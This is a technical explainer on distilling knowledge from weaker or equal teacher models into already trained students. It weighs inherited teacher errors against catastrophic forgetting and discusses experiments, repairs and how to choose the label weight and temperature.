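All of these models are image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Roth and colleagues report similar results on three other collections of photographs, of birds, cars and general objects. For these tests they retrained only the last layer of ImageNet models before distilling, so the models were still very similar to the originals. Their graphs for these collections, and the corresponding graph for the 400 pairs, average only the best quarter of the pairs at each accuracy gap, which makes naive distillation look better than it typically was.

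Naive distillation harmed students more when the teacher's training data differed from their own. Roth and colleagues retrained teachers on infographic images and then distilled them into ImageNet students. The students' accuracy fell substantially, especially with the less accurate teachers.

One side experiment suggests that the table may understate the damage. On 60 pairs, replacing the KL divergence with the cross-entropy between the teacher's soft targets and the student's probabilities lowered the average transfer delta by 1.2 points. Cross-entropy with soft targets has the same gradient as KL(teacher ‖ student), so this change should have made no difference if the main runs used that form. But the paper's formula puts the student first. If the code does too, the main results come from the reverse form, which moves confident students more slowly, and the usual form may do more harm.

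It is also uncertain how far these results apply to models still in training. Lu and Liu found that in language model pretraining, teachers smaller and less trained than the student could still improve it if the loss suitably balanced the teacher's predictions and the training data.

### Scores for each class

In 466 pairs of ImageNet models, Roth and colleagues found that the images only the teacher classified correctly were concentrated in a limited number of classes. The weaker the teacher, the more concentrated they were. These classes also tended to be related in meaning. The classes with the most such images were nearly twice as similar to one another as ImageNet classes in general, as measured by a language model. A teacher that is worse overall may therefore outperform the student on a group of related classes.

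Alballa and Canini (2024), in *Practical Insights into Knowledge Distillation for Pre-Trained Models*, measure learning as the rise in a student's accuracy on each class after distillation, and forgetting as the fall. They divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among ten participants and trained a network of the same design on each share. Each network then served as teacher to each of the other nine, making 90 pairs. They did this for five ways of dividing the data, including one in which all shares had the same mix of classes and one in which 91% of each participant's images came from a single class.

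The study's plain distillation gave true labels half the weight in the loss, so it was milder than naive distillation. It was still vulnerable to weak teachers, especially when the transfer set was the student's own training data. Where distillation improved the student, increasing an unlabelled transfer set from 500 to 5,000 images made the improvement larger.

The two scores separated methods that accuracy alone might have ranked together. With mutual learning, in which two networks train each other at the same time, students forgot very little but also learned little. Choosing the temperature and teacher weight separately for each pair gave the most learning under every division of the data. It reduced forgetting when most of each participant's images came from a single class, but increased it under two other divisions, which gave participants uneven random mixtures of classes. Alballa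 and Canini show these scores only in a plot, so they are better for comparing methods than for estimating how much a student will forget.

Gains and losses within a class also cancel out in per-class scores. Suppose the ten answers gained in the earlier example were seven foxes and three cats, and the 16 lost were two foxes and 14 cats. The student's score rises by 5 on foxes and falls by 11 on cats. Counting from the class scores gives 5 answers gained and 11 lost, when the true numbers are 10 and 16, though the net change is −6 either way. Per-class scores can understate gains and losses but can't overstate them. They are most useful when the two models learned from different classes, or when nobody kept the individual answers.

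### Comparing with the student before training

All of these measures require the student's results from before distillation. An engineer can ignore those earlier results if the student is untrained, because its accuracy is close to chance. Leaving them out for a trained student can hide that every version of the method made it worse.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) identifies two earlier studies that compared distilled students only with each other, and not with the same models before distillation. Both studies asked whether a very capable teacher can be too advanced for a small student. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated one study's mathematics experiments and added the missing comparison. The students were language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on worked solutions written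 by a teacher. On five sets of mathematics problems, most of the distilled students scored below the same model before distillation, so the original comparison had mostly ranked students by how much they lost.

The original study kept only solutions in which both of the teachers it compared reached the correct answer, so wrong final answers from the teacher cannot be the cause. Most students were smaller than their teachers, although some were larger. Any distillation into a capable student can therefore reduce its accuracy, not only distillation from a weaker teacher.

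The missing baseline had also made one method look better than it was. The earlier study proposed mixing solutions from two teachers, and students trained on the mixture scored higher. But that training used batches ten times as large for the same number of passes through the data, so it updated the student's weights only a tenth as often. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave ordinary distillation the same batch size, a student taught by the large teacher alone did as well or better. If training is harmful, the method that trains the student least will tend to score highest, and researchers can detect this only by comparing the results with the student's score before distillation.

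Distillation helped more where students had more to learn. Kajitsuka and colleagues selected 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average, and this time most students scored higher after distillation than before. But distillation helped little or did harm on four of these tasks with one pair of teachers and on five with another. These are single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the results for individual tasks are rough.

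The student's baseline score has to come from the same test procedure as its final score. Kajitsuka and colleagues gave the same prompt to every model, including the student before distillation. For image classifiers, the published accuracy of a downloaded model is not a safe baseline, because the test setup can differ. Roth and colleagues used fast data-loading software that they say may slightly change a model's measured performance, and a slight change is enough to hide a loss of 0.2 points or be mistaken for one.

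The comparison should also cover more than the task the engineer hopes to improve. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that distillation studies usually report how much of one main score the student retains and neglect other losses, such as poorer calibration, less robustness or changes in which requests it refuses. The paper recommends deciding in advance which abilities the student must keep for each intended use. If the student is already good, the engineer needs to test those abilities before training starts, because the student's original answers are the only record of what it could do.

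## Testing whether the loss is catastrophic forgetting

Counting gained and lost answers shows how much a student lost in distillation, but not why. The cause matters because a better teacher or true labels would reduce errors inherited from the teacher, whereas forgetting can occur even when every target is correct. Roth and colleagues attribute the losses in their experiments to catastrophic forgetting. Some forgetting probably occurred, but most of their results would look the same if the students had copied their teachers' mistakes.

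The idea of catastrophic forgetting comes from research on small neural networks in the 1980s. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trace the term to several works, including McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and French (1999). Kirkpatrick and colleagues also demonstrated the effect with a series of tasks made from the MNIST digits, each using a different fixed random shuffle of the pixels in every image. When a network moved on to a new shuffle, its performance on the earlier one dropped and kept dropping as training continued. The labels were correct throughout, so the network could not have learned these errors from a teacher. Networks trained on a mixture of all the tasks do not forget like this, because training can find weights that suit every task.

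### How a change for one input reaches another

Forgetting happens through interference, where an update made for one input changes the output on another because they share weights. A model with two weights is enough to show this. The model multiplies each of two input numbers by its weight and adds the results. With weights (1, 0), it outputs 1 on both input A = (1, 0) and input B = (1, 1).

Suppose training now requires B to give 0. The smallest change that achieves this subtracts 0.5 from each weight, so the new weights are (0.5, −0.5). B now gives 0, but A's output has fallen to 0.5, even though nobody trained on A.

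The weights (1, −1) would also produce 0 on B, and they would keep the output on A at 1. But they are further from the starting point, and training on B alone does not favor them. Gradient descent on B changes both weights equally and ends at (0.5, −0.5). If training instead alternates between the two inputs, correcting B to 0 and then A to 1, the output on A after each correction to B is 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, approaching 1. The error on A is temporary as long as A stays in the training data with its correct target.

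Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives an exact formula for models in which only a final linear layer is trainable. If the model had fitted task A perfectly, a change Δ in the weights raises the squared-error loss on A by

½ · Δᵀ Σ_A Δ

where Σ_A is the average of φφᵀ over the inputs of task A, and φ is the list of features that feed the final layer. This is half the average squared change in the model's output on those inputs. In the example, A's output changes by 0.5, so the loss rises by 0.125. The change that leads to (1, −1) does not affect A's output, so it costs nothing.

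Störk also shows that forgetting is unavoidable when two tasks share a direction in the feature space but need different weights along it, because no update can satisfy both. For example, making the input (2, 0) give 0 forces the first weight to 0, which also makes A's output 0. If the tasks use separate directions, the model can learn one without harming the other.

In a deep network, the gradients give a rough estimate of which answers are at risk. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) derives that a small training step changes the loss on a known example by about −η · g_known · g_new, where η is the step size and the g's are the gradients on the known example and the new data. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, learning the new data raises the loss on the known example. But the estimate can miss real damage. In the two-weight model, A starts with no error, so its gradient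 and the estimate are both zero, although the loss rises by 0.125.

### New data and new targets

Continual learning, the field that studies forgetting, usually deals with new data. For example, a network that can classify everyday objects might next have to learn bird species without access to the original photographs. Distillation into a trained student often uses familiar data with new targets. Roth and colleagues' students had already trained on ImageNet, and distillation used ImageNet photographs again. Mixing stored examples into training, a common remedy for forgetting, makes little sense here because distillation already uses the old examples, but with the teacher's outputs as targets.

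A student can therefore lose a correct answer either because the teacher gave it a wrong target or because updates for other inputs disturbed an answer that the teacher had right. In the two-weight model, if the teacher gives 0 on A, a student that matches it on A must also end at 0, whatever happens to B. If the teacher gives 1 on A and the student's output on A falls to 0.5 after a step on B, interference caused the drop.

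The two kinds of loss should also develop differently during training. When the teacher is right about an input in the transfer set, continued training should repair the interference, as it did for A. Inherited errors should accumulate as the student learns to match the teacher. An engineer can check for both patterns by testing several checkpoints from the same run on the transfer set.

Abilities that the transfer set does not exercise have no such protection. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a simple model that mixes an old and a new distribution, with share β on the old one. Minimising the usual KL divergence on new data alone drives β to zero, even though the model could represent both distributions. If the two do not overlap, the loss is −log(1 − β), which is 0.69 when the shares are equal and reaches zero only when β does.

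### Sorting the lost answers

A simple test of the cause of the loss is to compare the student's new answer with the teacher's on every test input that the student used to get right and now gets wrong.

| Teacher's answer | Student's new answer | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The teacher's wrong answer | Inherited error |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Interference, with some exceptions |
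| Right | Any wrong answer | Interference |

This test is based on the definitions of the two causes, and no experiments have validated it. It is better for estimating each cause's share of the loss over many inputs than for explaining any one answer.

The evidence for forgetting is strongest when the student becomes wrong on an input the teacher gets right. If a wrong answer became as probable as the right one in the student's output, the gradient on that input would push the right answer back ahead, because the teacher gives it more probability. Small steps on that input alone therefore cannot make the student wrong, so the change must come from elsewhere, usually from updates for other inputs.

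Those other updates may still contain the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher labels many cats "fox", the student may start to do the same, even on a photograph the teacher labels correctly. The test counts this as interference, although a better teacher would have prevented it. These losses should be concentrated in the classes the teacher often confuses.

A wrong answer that differs from the teacher's is weaker evidence of forgetting, because partly imitating the teacher can also produce one. Suppose the student gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.05 for fox, while the teacher gives 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. The gradient, the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, is (0.45, 0, −0.45). If a step of size 1 acted directly on the logits, the student's probabilities would become about 0.38, 0.53 and 0.09. The student would now predict "dog", which neither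 model predicted before, even though no other input was involved. An engineer who has kept both models' original probabilities can easily find such cases by looking for new answers that were already a close second for the student and that the teacher rated above the right answer.

An error can also look inherited by coincidence. If the teacher mistakes a cat for a fox, "fox" is probably the student's most likely mistake too, whatever causes the student's error. To estimate how often this happens, an engineer can distil the same student from a different teacher of similar accuracy and count how many of the lost answers match the first teacher's mistakes. Stanton and colleagues used a similar comparison to correct their measure of agreement.

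For example, suppose a student loses 16 answers that only it had right and 8 that both models had right. Of the 16, 11 now match the teacher's mistake, so at most 11 of the 24 losses are directly inherited. The 8 that both models had right suggest interference, and the other 5 need a closer look. If 4 of the 16 would have matched by coincidence, the number of copied mistakes is closer to 7.

### Evidence from pairs of ImageNet models

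The most direct sign of forgetting in Roth and colleagues' results is that PiT-XS lost 0.71 points of accuracy even though its teacher, CoaT-lite-mini, was 0.90 points more accurate. If the student's only changes had been to adopt the teacher's corrections and mistakes at equal rates, it would have improved. It must therefore have lost answers that both models had right, or adopted the teacher's mistakes at a higher rate than its corrections, but the change in accuracy alone cannot show which.

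The PiT-XS result comes from a single pair, and repeated runs can differ. Two of Roth and colleagues' tables imply losses of 0.55 and 0.85 points for what appears to be the same pair, XCiT-P16 with ResMLP-36. However, results from the 400 pairs on the smaller transfer set are consistent with the PiT-XS result, since many stronger teachers there also failed to improve their students.

Part of the loss may also come from the training procedure rather than the teacher. The training used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, and it may have processed images differently from the student's original training. An engineer can measure such effects by distilling the student from a frozen copy of itself with the same settings. The copy has no new mistakes to pass on, so any lost accuracy comes from the training procedure.

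Roth and colleagues also distilled students from three teachers in turn. If each teacher had added to what the student knew, the final gain should have exceeded the gain from the best teacher alone. With naive distillation, it was close to the average of the three separate gains.

| Student | Average of three single teachers | Best single teacher | All three in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-P16 | +0.47 | +1.31 | +0.48 |
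| Twins | −0.04 | +0.63 | +0.01 |
| PiT-B | +0.69 | +1.39 | +0.80 |

The students evidently lost much of what they had learned from earlier teachers. Roth and colleagues describe this as overwriting, but a student could also lose an earlier correction by copying a later teacher that is wrong where the earlier one was right. Accuracy scores do not distinguish between these explanations, but the test for inherited errors would.

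Their experiments with feature matching are harder to explain by copied answers alone. In feature matching, the student learns to predict the true label and also to reproduce either the teacher's internal representation of an image or the similarities between the teacher's representations of different images. Students learned about as much from their teachers as with ordinary distillation but lost much more of their earlier knowledge. Reorganising the student's internal features probably disturbed many answers at once, as interference would, though these students might also have copied more mistakes.

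Roth and colleagues also found that convolutional networks were more prone to losing existing knowledge than other architectures, and that larger students took in new knowledge more easily. Wrong targets alone would not explain as easily why some architectures suffered more than others from the same teachers.

### Repairs from continual learning

If a method designed to prevent forgetting also prevents the loss of accuracy in distillation, forgetting seems a natural explanation for that loss. This reasoning works well when all the new targets are correct, as they were in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' experiments with shuffled digits. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

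L = L_new + (c / 2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, so the more important weights are harder to change. With this penalty, the network learned new shuffles and still performed well on the old ones. A penalty that treated all the weights alike reduced forgetting but restricted the weights too much for the network to learn the new task.

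Similar repairs work for language models. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning made a 14-billion-parameter model perform worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Mixing in data similar to the original training data and adding a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model almost eliminated the forgetting, and the models learned the new task only slightly less well.

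Roth and colleagues tried two repairs in distillation. One keeps a second copy of the student's weights, which moves slowly towards the weights in training:

slow weights ← τ · slow weights + (1 − τ) · fast weights

The final setting was τ = 0.9999, with an update at every other training step. After 10,000 updates, the original weights still make up about 37% of the slow copy. Averaging the weights this way raised the median success rate to 80%. Because the loss also included true labels, that rate should be compared with the rate of just over 40% for labels without weight averaging, not with the rate for naive distillation. The slow copy also learned less from much stronger teachers, because averaging limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

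The other repair changes the training targets. For each training image, if the teacher gives the true answer a higher probability than the original student does, the student trains to match the teacher. Otherwise, it trains to match a frozen copy of its original self. This method raised the success rate to 92.5%. On the full ImageNet data, 31 of the 32 pairs improved. With CoaT-lite-mini as the teacher, PiT-XS gained 0.23 points instead of losing 0.71, and ConvNeXt gained 0.12 instead of losing 1.57.

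The individual answers show the same improvement. Averaged over the teachers, the share of test images that only the student got right fell by no more than 0.13 points for any student. The share that only the teacher got right fell by 0.16 to 0.74 points, mostly because the student had learned those answers.

These successes do not prove that forgetting caused the original losses, because both repairs also block the teacher's errors. Weight averaging keeps the student close to its starting point, which limits both interference and copying from the teacher. Choosing the targets image by image blocks errors more directly. The teacher's mistake rarely becomes a target when the student is right, because the student usually gives the true answer a higher probability. Roth and colleagues also tested a version without labels, which chose the more confident model. It used the teacher's prediction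 for only 9% of the images that the student alone classified correctly, compared with 72% of those that the teacher alone classified correctly.

Two more runs could help to separate the causes. In the first, the engineer removes the training images that only the student gets right and distils naively on the rest. This removes the teacher's most harmful mistakes without protecting the student's other answers. In the second, the engineer keeps those images with the teacher's targets but uses the student's original outputs as the targets for images that both models get right. This protects the shared answers and leaves the mistakes in place. If the first run recovers most of the lost accuracy, the main cause was probably copying the teacher's mistakes. If the second run does, the main cause was probably interference. Both runs need true labels for the transfer set.

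Some of the best evidence for interference is the loss that remained after the repair. When PiT-B learned from three teachers in turn, with the choice of targets in place, it lost its earlier knowledge faster as training moved it further from its original weights. Starting with the strongest teacher led to disproportionately more forgetting, which Roth and colleagues attribute to the student moving away from those weights more quickly. The repair had already filtered out most of the teachers' mistakes, so copying them is a less likely explanation for these losses.

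### Forgetting with no wrong answers to copy

Experiments on language models show that large losses can occur even when every training answer is correct. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers written by a much larger model, keeping only the correct ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions improved by 11.1 points on that task but lost an average of 38.5 points on others. When trained on arithmetic puzzles instead, it gained 25.5 points on the puzzles and lost 36.4 on other tasks. The models could have picked up the teacher's style or answer format, which can also lower a score, but they had no wrong final answers to copy.

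In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that would predict how much a model forgets. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when the answers it generates are correct. When both methods reached the same performance on a new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. This held for a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and for a model that controls a simulated robot.

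To test possible predictors, they needed an experiment small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a small network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. For the digits, it only had to get the parity right, so any even digit was a correct answer for an image of a 4. They then continued training on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy the network lost on clothing. Different runs used different sets of correct answers, including one that labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1".

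The KL divergence from the starting network to the fine-tuned one, measured on the digits, predicted forgetting best. A curve fitted to this divergence had an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved and 0.52 to 0.55 for changes in internal activations. At a given divergence, the training method made no difference to forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose, from the correct labels, those that kept the network closest to its starting outputs, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

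The later training included no clothing images, and its digit labels were all correct, so the network had no wrong answers about clothing to learn. The experiment therefore isolates forgetting, whereas in distillation from a weaker teacher the student can also learn the teacher's errors. It also shows that targets can harm a model simply by differing from its existing outputs, even if they are equally correct.

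The relationship was weaker in language models, where R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain how a larger divergence on the new task disrupts older knowledge. They tested only models of moderate size and did not study reinforcement learning methods that train on data from an earlier or different version of the model.

Later comparisons are mixed. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, more divergence often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so they are weak evidence against the relationship, but a reason not to treat it as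 a law. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommends the divergence as a practical way to estimate forgetting and cites the R² of 0.96, although 0.71 is the more relevant figure for a language model.

The divergence is easy to measure during a distillation run because it requires only the transfer set and a copy of the original student. Before training, an engineer can calculate the value it would reach if the student fully matched the teacher, which is the teacher's own divergence from the original student. But the divergence also rises when the student learns a correct answer or copies a wrong one, so it does not show the cause of a loss. It is more useful as a signal to test abilities that the transfer set does not cover.

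The risk to each of those abilities may depend on how closely it resembles the training task. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a language model to match a copy of itself that had access to extra information, such as feedback. Training on mathematics raised the model's score on competition problems from 32.7% to 56.4%, but lowered its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 62.9% to 58.7%, and on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5%. Scores mostly improved on tasks that were either very similar to the training data or very different from it. The largest losses were on tasks in between, which Wang and colleagues suggest are close enough for the training to affect them but not close enough to benefit.

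The two-weight model shows why an update can leave the outputs on unrelated inputs intact. The update for B leaves the output on (1, −1) at 1 because that input is at right angles to B. The same update halves the output on A, which partly overlaps with B.

### The same loss with the student's earlier self as teacher

The distillation loss can also prevent forgetting. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) used it to teach an image classifier a new task without its old training data. They first recorded the original network's old-class outputs on each new image. They then trained the network on the new labels, using a distillation loss with a temperature of 2 to keep its old-class outputs close to the recorded ones.

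The teacher here is an earlier copy of the student. The two give identical outputs when training begins, so the gradient of the distillation loss is zero. As the student learns the new task, its outputs for the old classes change, and the gradient grows and pushes them back. With a different, weaker teacher, the same loss starts pushing the student away from its original outputs at the first step.

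Li and Hoiem's original network had an accuracy of 57.0% on ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning on bird photographs reduced this to 50.9%, although all the bird labels were correct. With the distillation loss, ImageNet accuracy was 54.7%, and accuracy on birds was slightly higher, at 57.7% compared with 57.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

In both of these runs, Li and Hoiem first trained the new output layer for birds while the rest of the network stayed fixed. Without this warm-up, fine-tuning reduced ImageNet accuracy to 42.5%, while the distillation loss kept it at 53.5%. A new output layer starts with random weights, which cause large early corrections that can damage the features other tasks share. Ordinary distillation between two finished classifiers adds no new layer, which may be why Roth and colleagues saw no benefit from training only the student's linear layers for the first epoch.

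Simpler ways of limiting changes to the network worked less well than preserving its outputs. Cutting the learning rate of the shared layers to a tenth left ImageNet accuracy at 52.2% and lowered accuracy on birds to 54.9%. Penalising changes to the weights was also less effective. Li and Hoiem suggest that many small changes in the weights can add up to a large change in the output, which would also explain why Shenfeld and colleagues found that changes in the weights predicted forgetting poorly.

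Preserving a network's outputs on new images protects its old knowledge only if those images draw on that knowledge. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that the new data may be a poor sample of the old task, and that the method can help when the new and old data look similar. When Li and Hoiem's new task was handwritten digits, ImageNet accuracy fell from about 57% to 49.8% even with the distillation loss, and to 47.0% without it. Images of digits show little about how the network tells one animal from another, so matching its outputs on them protects little of that ability.

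A few samples of an earlier language model's text protect less against forgetting than the full set of probabilities that Li and Hoiem preserved. Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting when they trained models on correct answers that the same models had written before training. Sampled answers carry much less information than full probabilities, and these answers covered only the task the models were learning.

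## Choosing the teacher's weight and the student's starting point

Including true labels in the loss along with the teacher's predictions changes the target that the student learns. If the teacher's weight is small enough, the correct answer still has the highest probability in that target, even where the teacher is confidently wrong. Labels help less when the student has already learned them, so the best weight depends on the student's starting point as well as the teacher's strength.

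### The mixed target

At T = 1, the gradient of the teacher term for answer k is qₖ − pₖ, the student's probability minus the teacher's. The gradient of the label term is qₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. Weighting the two and adding them gives

λ · (qₖ − pₖ) + (1 − λ) · (qₖ − yₖ) = qₖ − [(1 − λ) · yₖ + λ · pₖ]

The student therefore trains exactly as if the mixture in square brackets were its only target. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) write the loss in the same form in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*. In the earlier three-class example, class 1 is right and the teacher gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), so with λ = 0.5 the mixed target is (0.60, 0.35, 0.05). A student that starts at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) loses some confidence but still picks class 1.

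In the mixed target, the right answer has probability 1 − λ + λ · p_right, and the teacher's wrong answer has λ · p_wrong. Write m for the margin by which the teacher prefers the wrong answer, p_wrong − p_right. The right answer stays on top as long as 1 − λ is greater than λ · m, which means

λ < 1 / (1 + m)

For the teacher in the example, m = 0.5 and the limit is 2/3. The margin is always less than 1, so at T = 1 any λ up to 0.5 keeps the right answer ranked first, however confident the teacher is.

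At other temperatures, the two terms of the loss use different probabilities, so no single target reproduces both. The limit is still easy to find, because the student's answer switches where its logits for the two answers are equal. With the T² factor in the loss, the condition becomes λ < 1 / (1 + T · m), where m is now the margin between the teacher's softened probabilities. The table applies this condition to the three wrong teachers from the earlier section on confidence.

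| Teacher's probabilities | Margin at T = 1 | Limit on λ at T = 1 | Limit on λ at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

An even split between teacher and labels is therefore safe at T = 1, but at T = 4 a very confident teacher can override the label. A teacher weight of 1 / (1 + T) or less is safe with any teacher. That limit is 0.5 at T = 1 and 0.2 at T = 4.

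An engineer can also set the weight separately for each input. *Improve Knowledge Distillation via Label Revision and Data Selection* (2024) does this for inputs that the teacher gets wrong, mixing in just enough of the label to put the true class first. In its example, the teacher wrongly picks the third of four classes, with probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3). The teacher's weight can be as high as 0.83 if the true class is the fourth, but only 0.71 if it is the first or second. Mixing leaves the proportions among the wrong classes unchanged, so the student still learns which classes resemble each other.

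This protection covers only labelled inputs. On an unlabelled input, the teacher's probabilities are the whole target, as in naive distillation. Even a correct target on every training image doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a new one. If the teacher gives "fox" a high probability on many cats, the mixed targets still raise the student's probability of "fox" on cats in general, and the student may misclassify a cat that it previously got right by a small margin.

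### Labels and a student that already knows them

Roth and colleagues found no learning rate at which naive distillation worked on average, though 0.0001 generally did best. When they added true labels, they searched four values of λ (0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5) and four temperatures (0.1, 1, 4 and 10) along with the learning rate. Smaller values of λ worked better with weaker teachers, and larger values with stronger ones. A temperature of 0.1 limited both harm and gain, and temperatures above 1 brought no benefit.

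The limit on λ may explain part of the temperature result. At T = 0.1, the teacher can override a label only if λ is above 0.91, far higher than any value in the search. At T = 10, an extremely confident teacher could do so with λ just above 0.09. These figures assume the usual form of the divergence, which Roth and colleagues may not have used.

At T = 1, every λ in the search was low enough that the right answer had the highest probability in every training target. Yet adding labels raised the median success rate only from 32.5% to just over 40%, probably in part because the students had already trained on these photographs with these labels. If a student gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the label's gradient on that answer is only −0.01, before weighting. The teacher's gradient can be many times larger, so the label does little to counter it until the student's probability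 for the right answer has fallen.

Roth and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces each label with a slightly less certain one. This raised the success rate to 54%, but students of weaker teachers still consistently lost accuracy. No single combination of λ and temperature suited all pairs, so they concluded that even with labels, ordinary distillation is a poor general method for trained students.

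### Untrained students in image classification

An untrained student has no earlier performance to degrade, so the relevant comparison is with the same network trained on labels alone. In early experiments, both equal and weaker teachers could improve a student over that baseline.

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained a network, then trained a second one of the same design from new random weights to match the first. They did this with four sizes of DenseNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Every student had a lower test error than its teacher. The average reduction was about 1.0 percentage point, and the smallest network's error fell from 18.25% to 16.95%.

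These students learned only from the teacher's outputs. When the loss also included the true labels, the average reduction was smaller, about 0.6 points. This seems to be weak evidence against using labels, because teachers generally reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training images, as Furlanello and colleagues point out. Such a teacher's top answer matches the label on every training image, so the student has no wrong answers to copy there.

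Their language-model teachers, by contrast, were far from fitting their training text perfectly, and distillation worked only when the loss also included labels. The need for labels therefore depends on how often the teacher is wrong on the transfer set. An engineer who plans to use λ = 1 should measure that error rate first.

Yuan and colleagues used small networks to teach larger, more accurate ones, with a loss that always included the true labels. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet18 reached 75.87% accuracy when trained on labels alone and 77.28% when MobileNetV2, which scored only 68.38%, was its teacher. A much stronger student, ResNeXt29, improved from 81.03% to 81.53% with the same teacher.

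They then tried barely trained teachers. A ResNet18 trained for one pass over the data classified only 15.48% of test images correctly. It still raised MobileNetV2's accuracy from 68.38% to 70.65%, a gain of 2.27 points, compared with 2.67 points from a fully trained ResNet18. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, a teacher with 9.41% accuracy raised two students' accuracy by 1.16 and 0.15 points.

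A teacher with so few right answers can't have taught the student much about the photographs. Yuan and colleagues argue that its outputs worked like label smoothing. In ordinary label smoothing, the target is (1 − λ) times the true label plus λ times an equal probability for every class, which is the mixed target for a teacher that gives every class the same probability. Equal probabilities don't favor any wrong answer, so the right answer stays on top at any λ below 1. The smoother target discourages the student from becoming overconfident on its training images, which can improve its accuracy on new ones. A barely trained teacher, especially at high temperature, gives nearly equal probabilities and so has a similar effect.

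Yuan and colleagues tested an artificial teacher that gave the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divided the rest equally among the other classes, then softened its outputs with a temperature of at least 20. These outputs contained no information about which classes look alike. MobileNetV2 still gained 2.50 points, almost as much as from a real teacher, whereas ordinary label smoothing gave only 0.94.

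Furlanello and colleagues found that resemblances between classes played a larger role. When they kept each teacher's highest probability in place but shuffled the others among the remaining classes, the average improvement fell from about 1.0 point to 0.4. Smoothing may explain part of the benefit of an equal teacher, but resemblances between classes evidently explain much of the rest.

Anyone who sees a gain from a weak teacher can run the same control. If an artificial teacher raises the student's accuracy just as much, the student has probably learned nothing specific from the weak teacher. Roth and colleagues' results with label smoothing suggest that such a gain is also less likely to carry over to a student that is already trained.

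### Pretraining a language model with a weaker teacher

Lu and Liu ran the most thorough test of λ. They studied pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Their main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages. They paired it with each of 24 teachers, which came in four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, with each size trained on six amounts of text from 10 to 300 billion tokens. For every teacher, they tried λ at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with T = 1. The baseline was the same student at λ = 0, trained on the same text in the same order.

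Lu and Liu measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. "In-domain" perplexity is measured on unseen text from the same source as the training data. They also measured perplexity on 11 other collections of text and accuracy on 15 multiple-choice tests. They report relative changes, so a 0.7% gain on the baseline's average accuracy of about 40% is only 0.3 percentage points.

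With a teacher of 0.7 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, pure matching (λ = 1) worsened the student's in-domain perplexity by 21.8% and its accuracy on the multiple-choice tests by 3.3%. At λ = 0.2, perplexity worsened by 0.3% and accuracy improved by 0.7%. The table shows the results for all six teachers of this size. The perplexities at λ = 1 are calculated from the baseline's perplexity of 12.2 and the percentage changes that Lu and Liu report.

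| Teacher's training tokens | Teacher's perplexity | Student's perplexity, λ = 1 | Student's perplexity, λ = 0.2 | Accuracy change, λ = 1 | Accuracy change, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 21.2 | 20.5 | 12.5 | −8.6% | −0.5% |
| 30 billion | 16.3 | 16.0 | 12.3 | −4.5% | +1.3% |
| 50 billion | 14.9 | 14.8 | 12.2 | −3.3% | +0.7% |
| 80 billion | 14.0 | 14.1 | 12.2 | −1.8% | +0.9% |
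| 100 billion | 13.7 | 13.8 | 12.1 | −3.3% | +0.7% |
| 300 billion | 12.5 | 13.0 | 12.1 | −0.3% | +1.5% |

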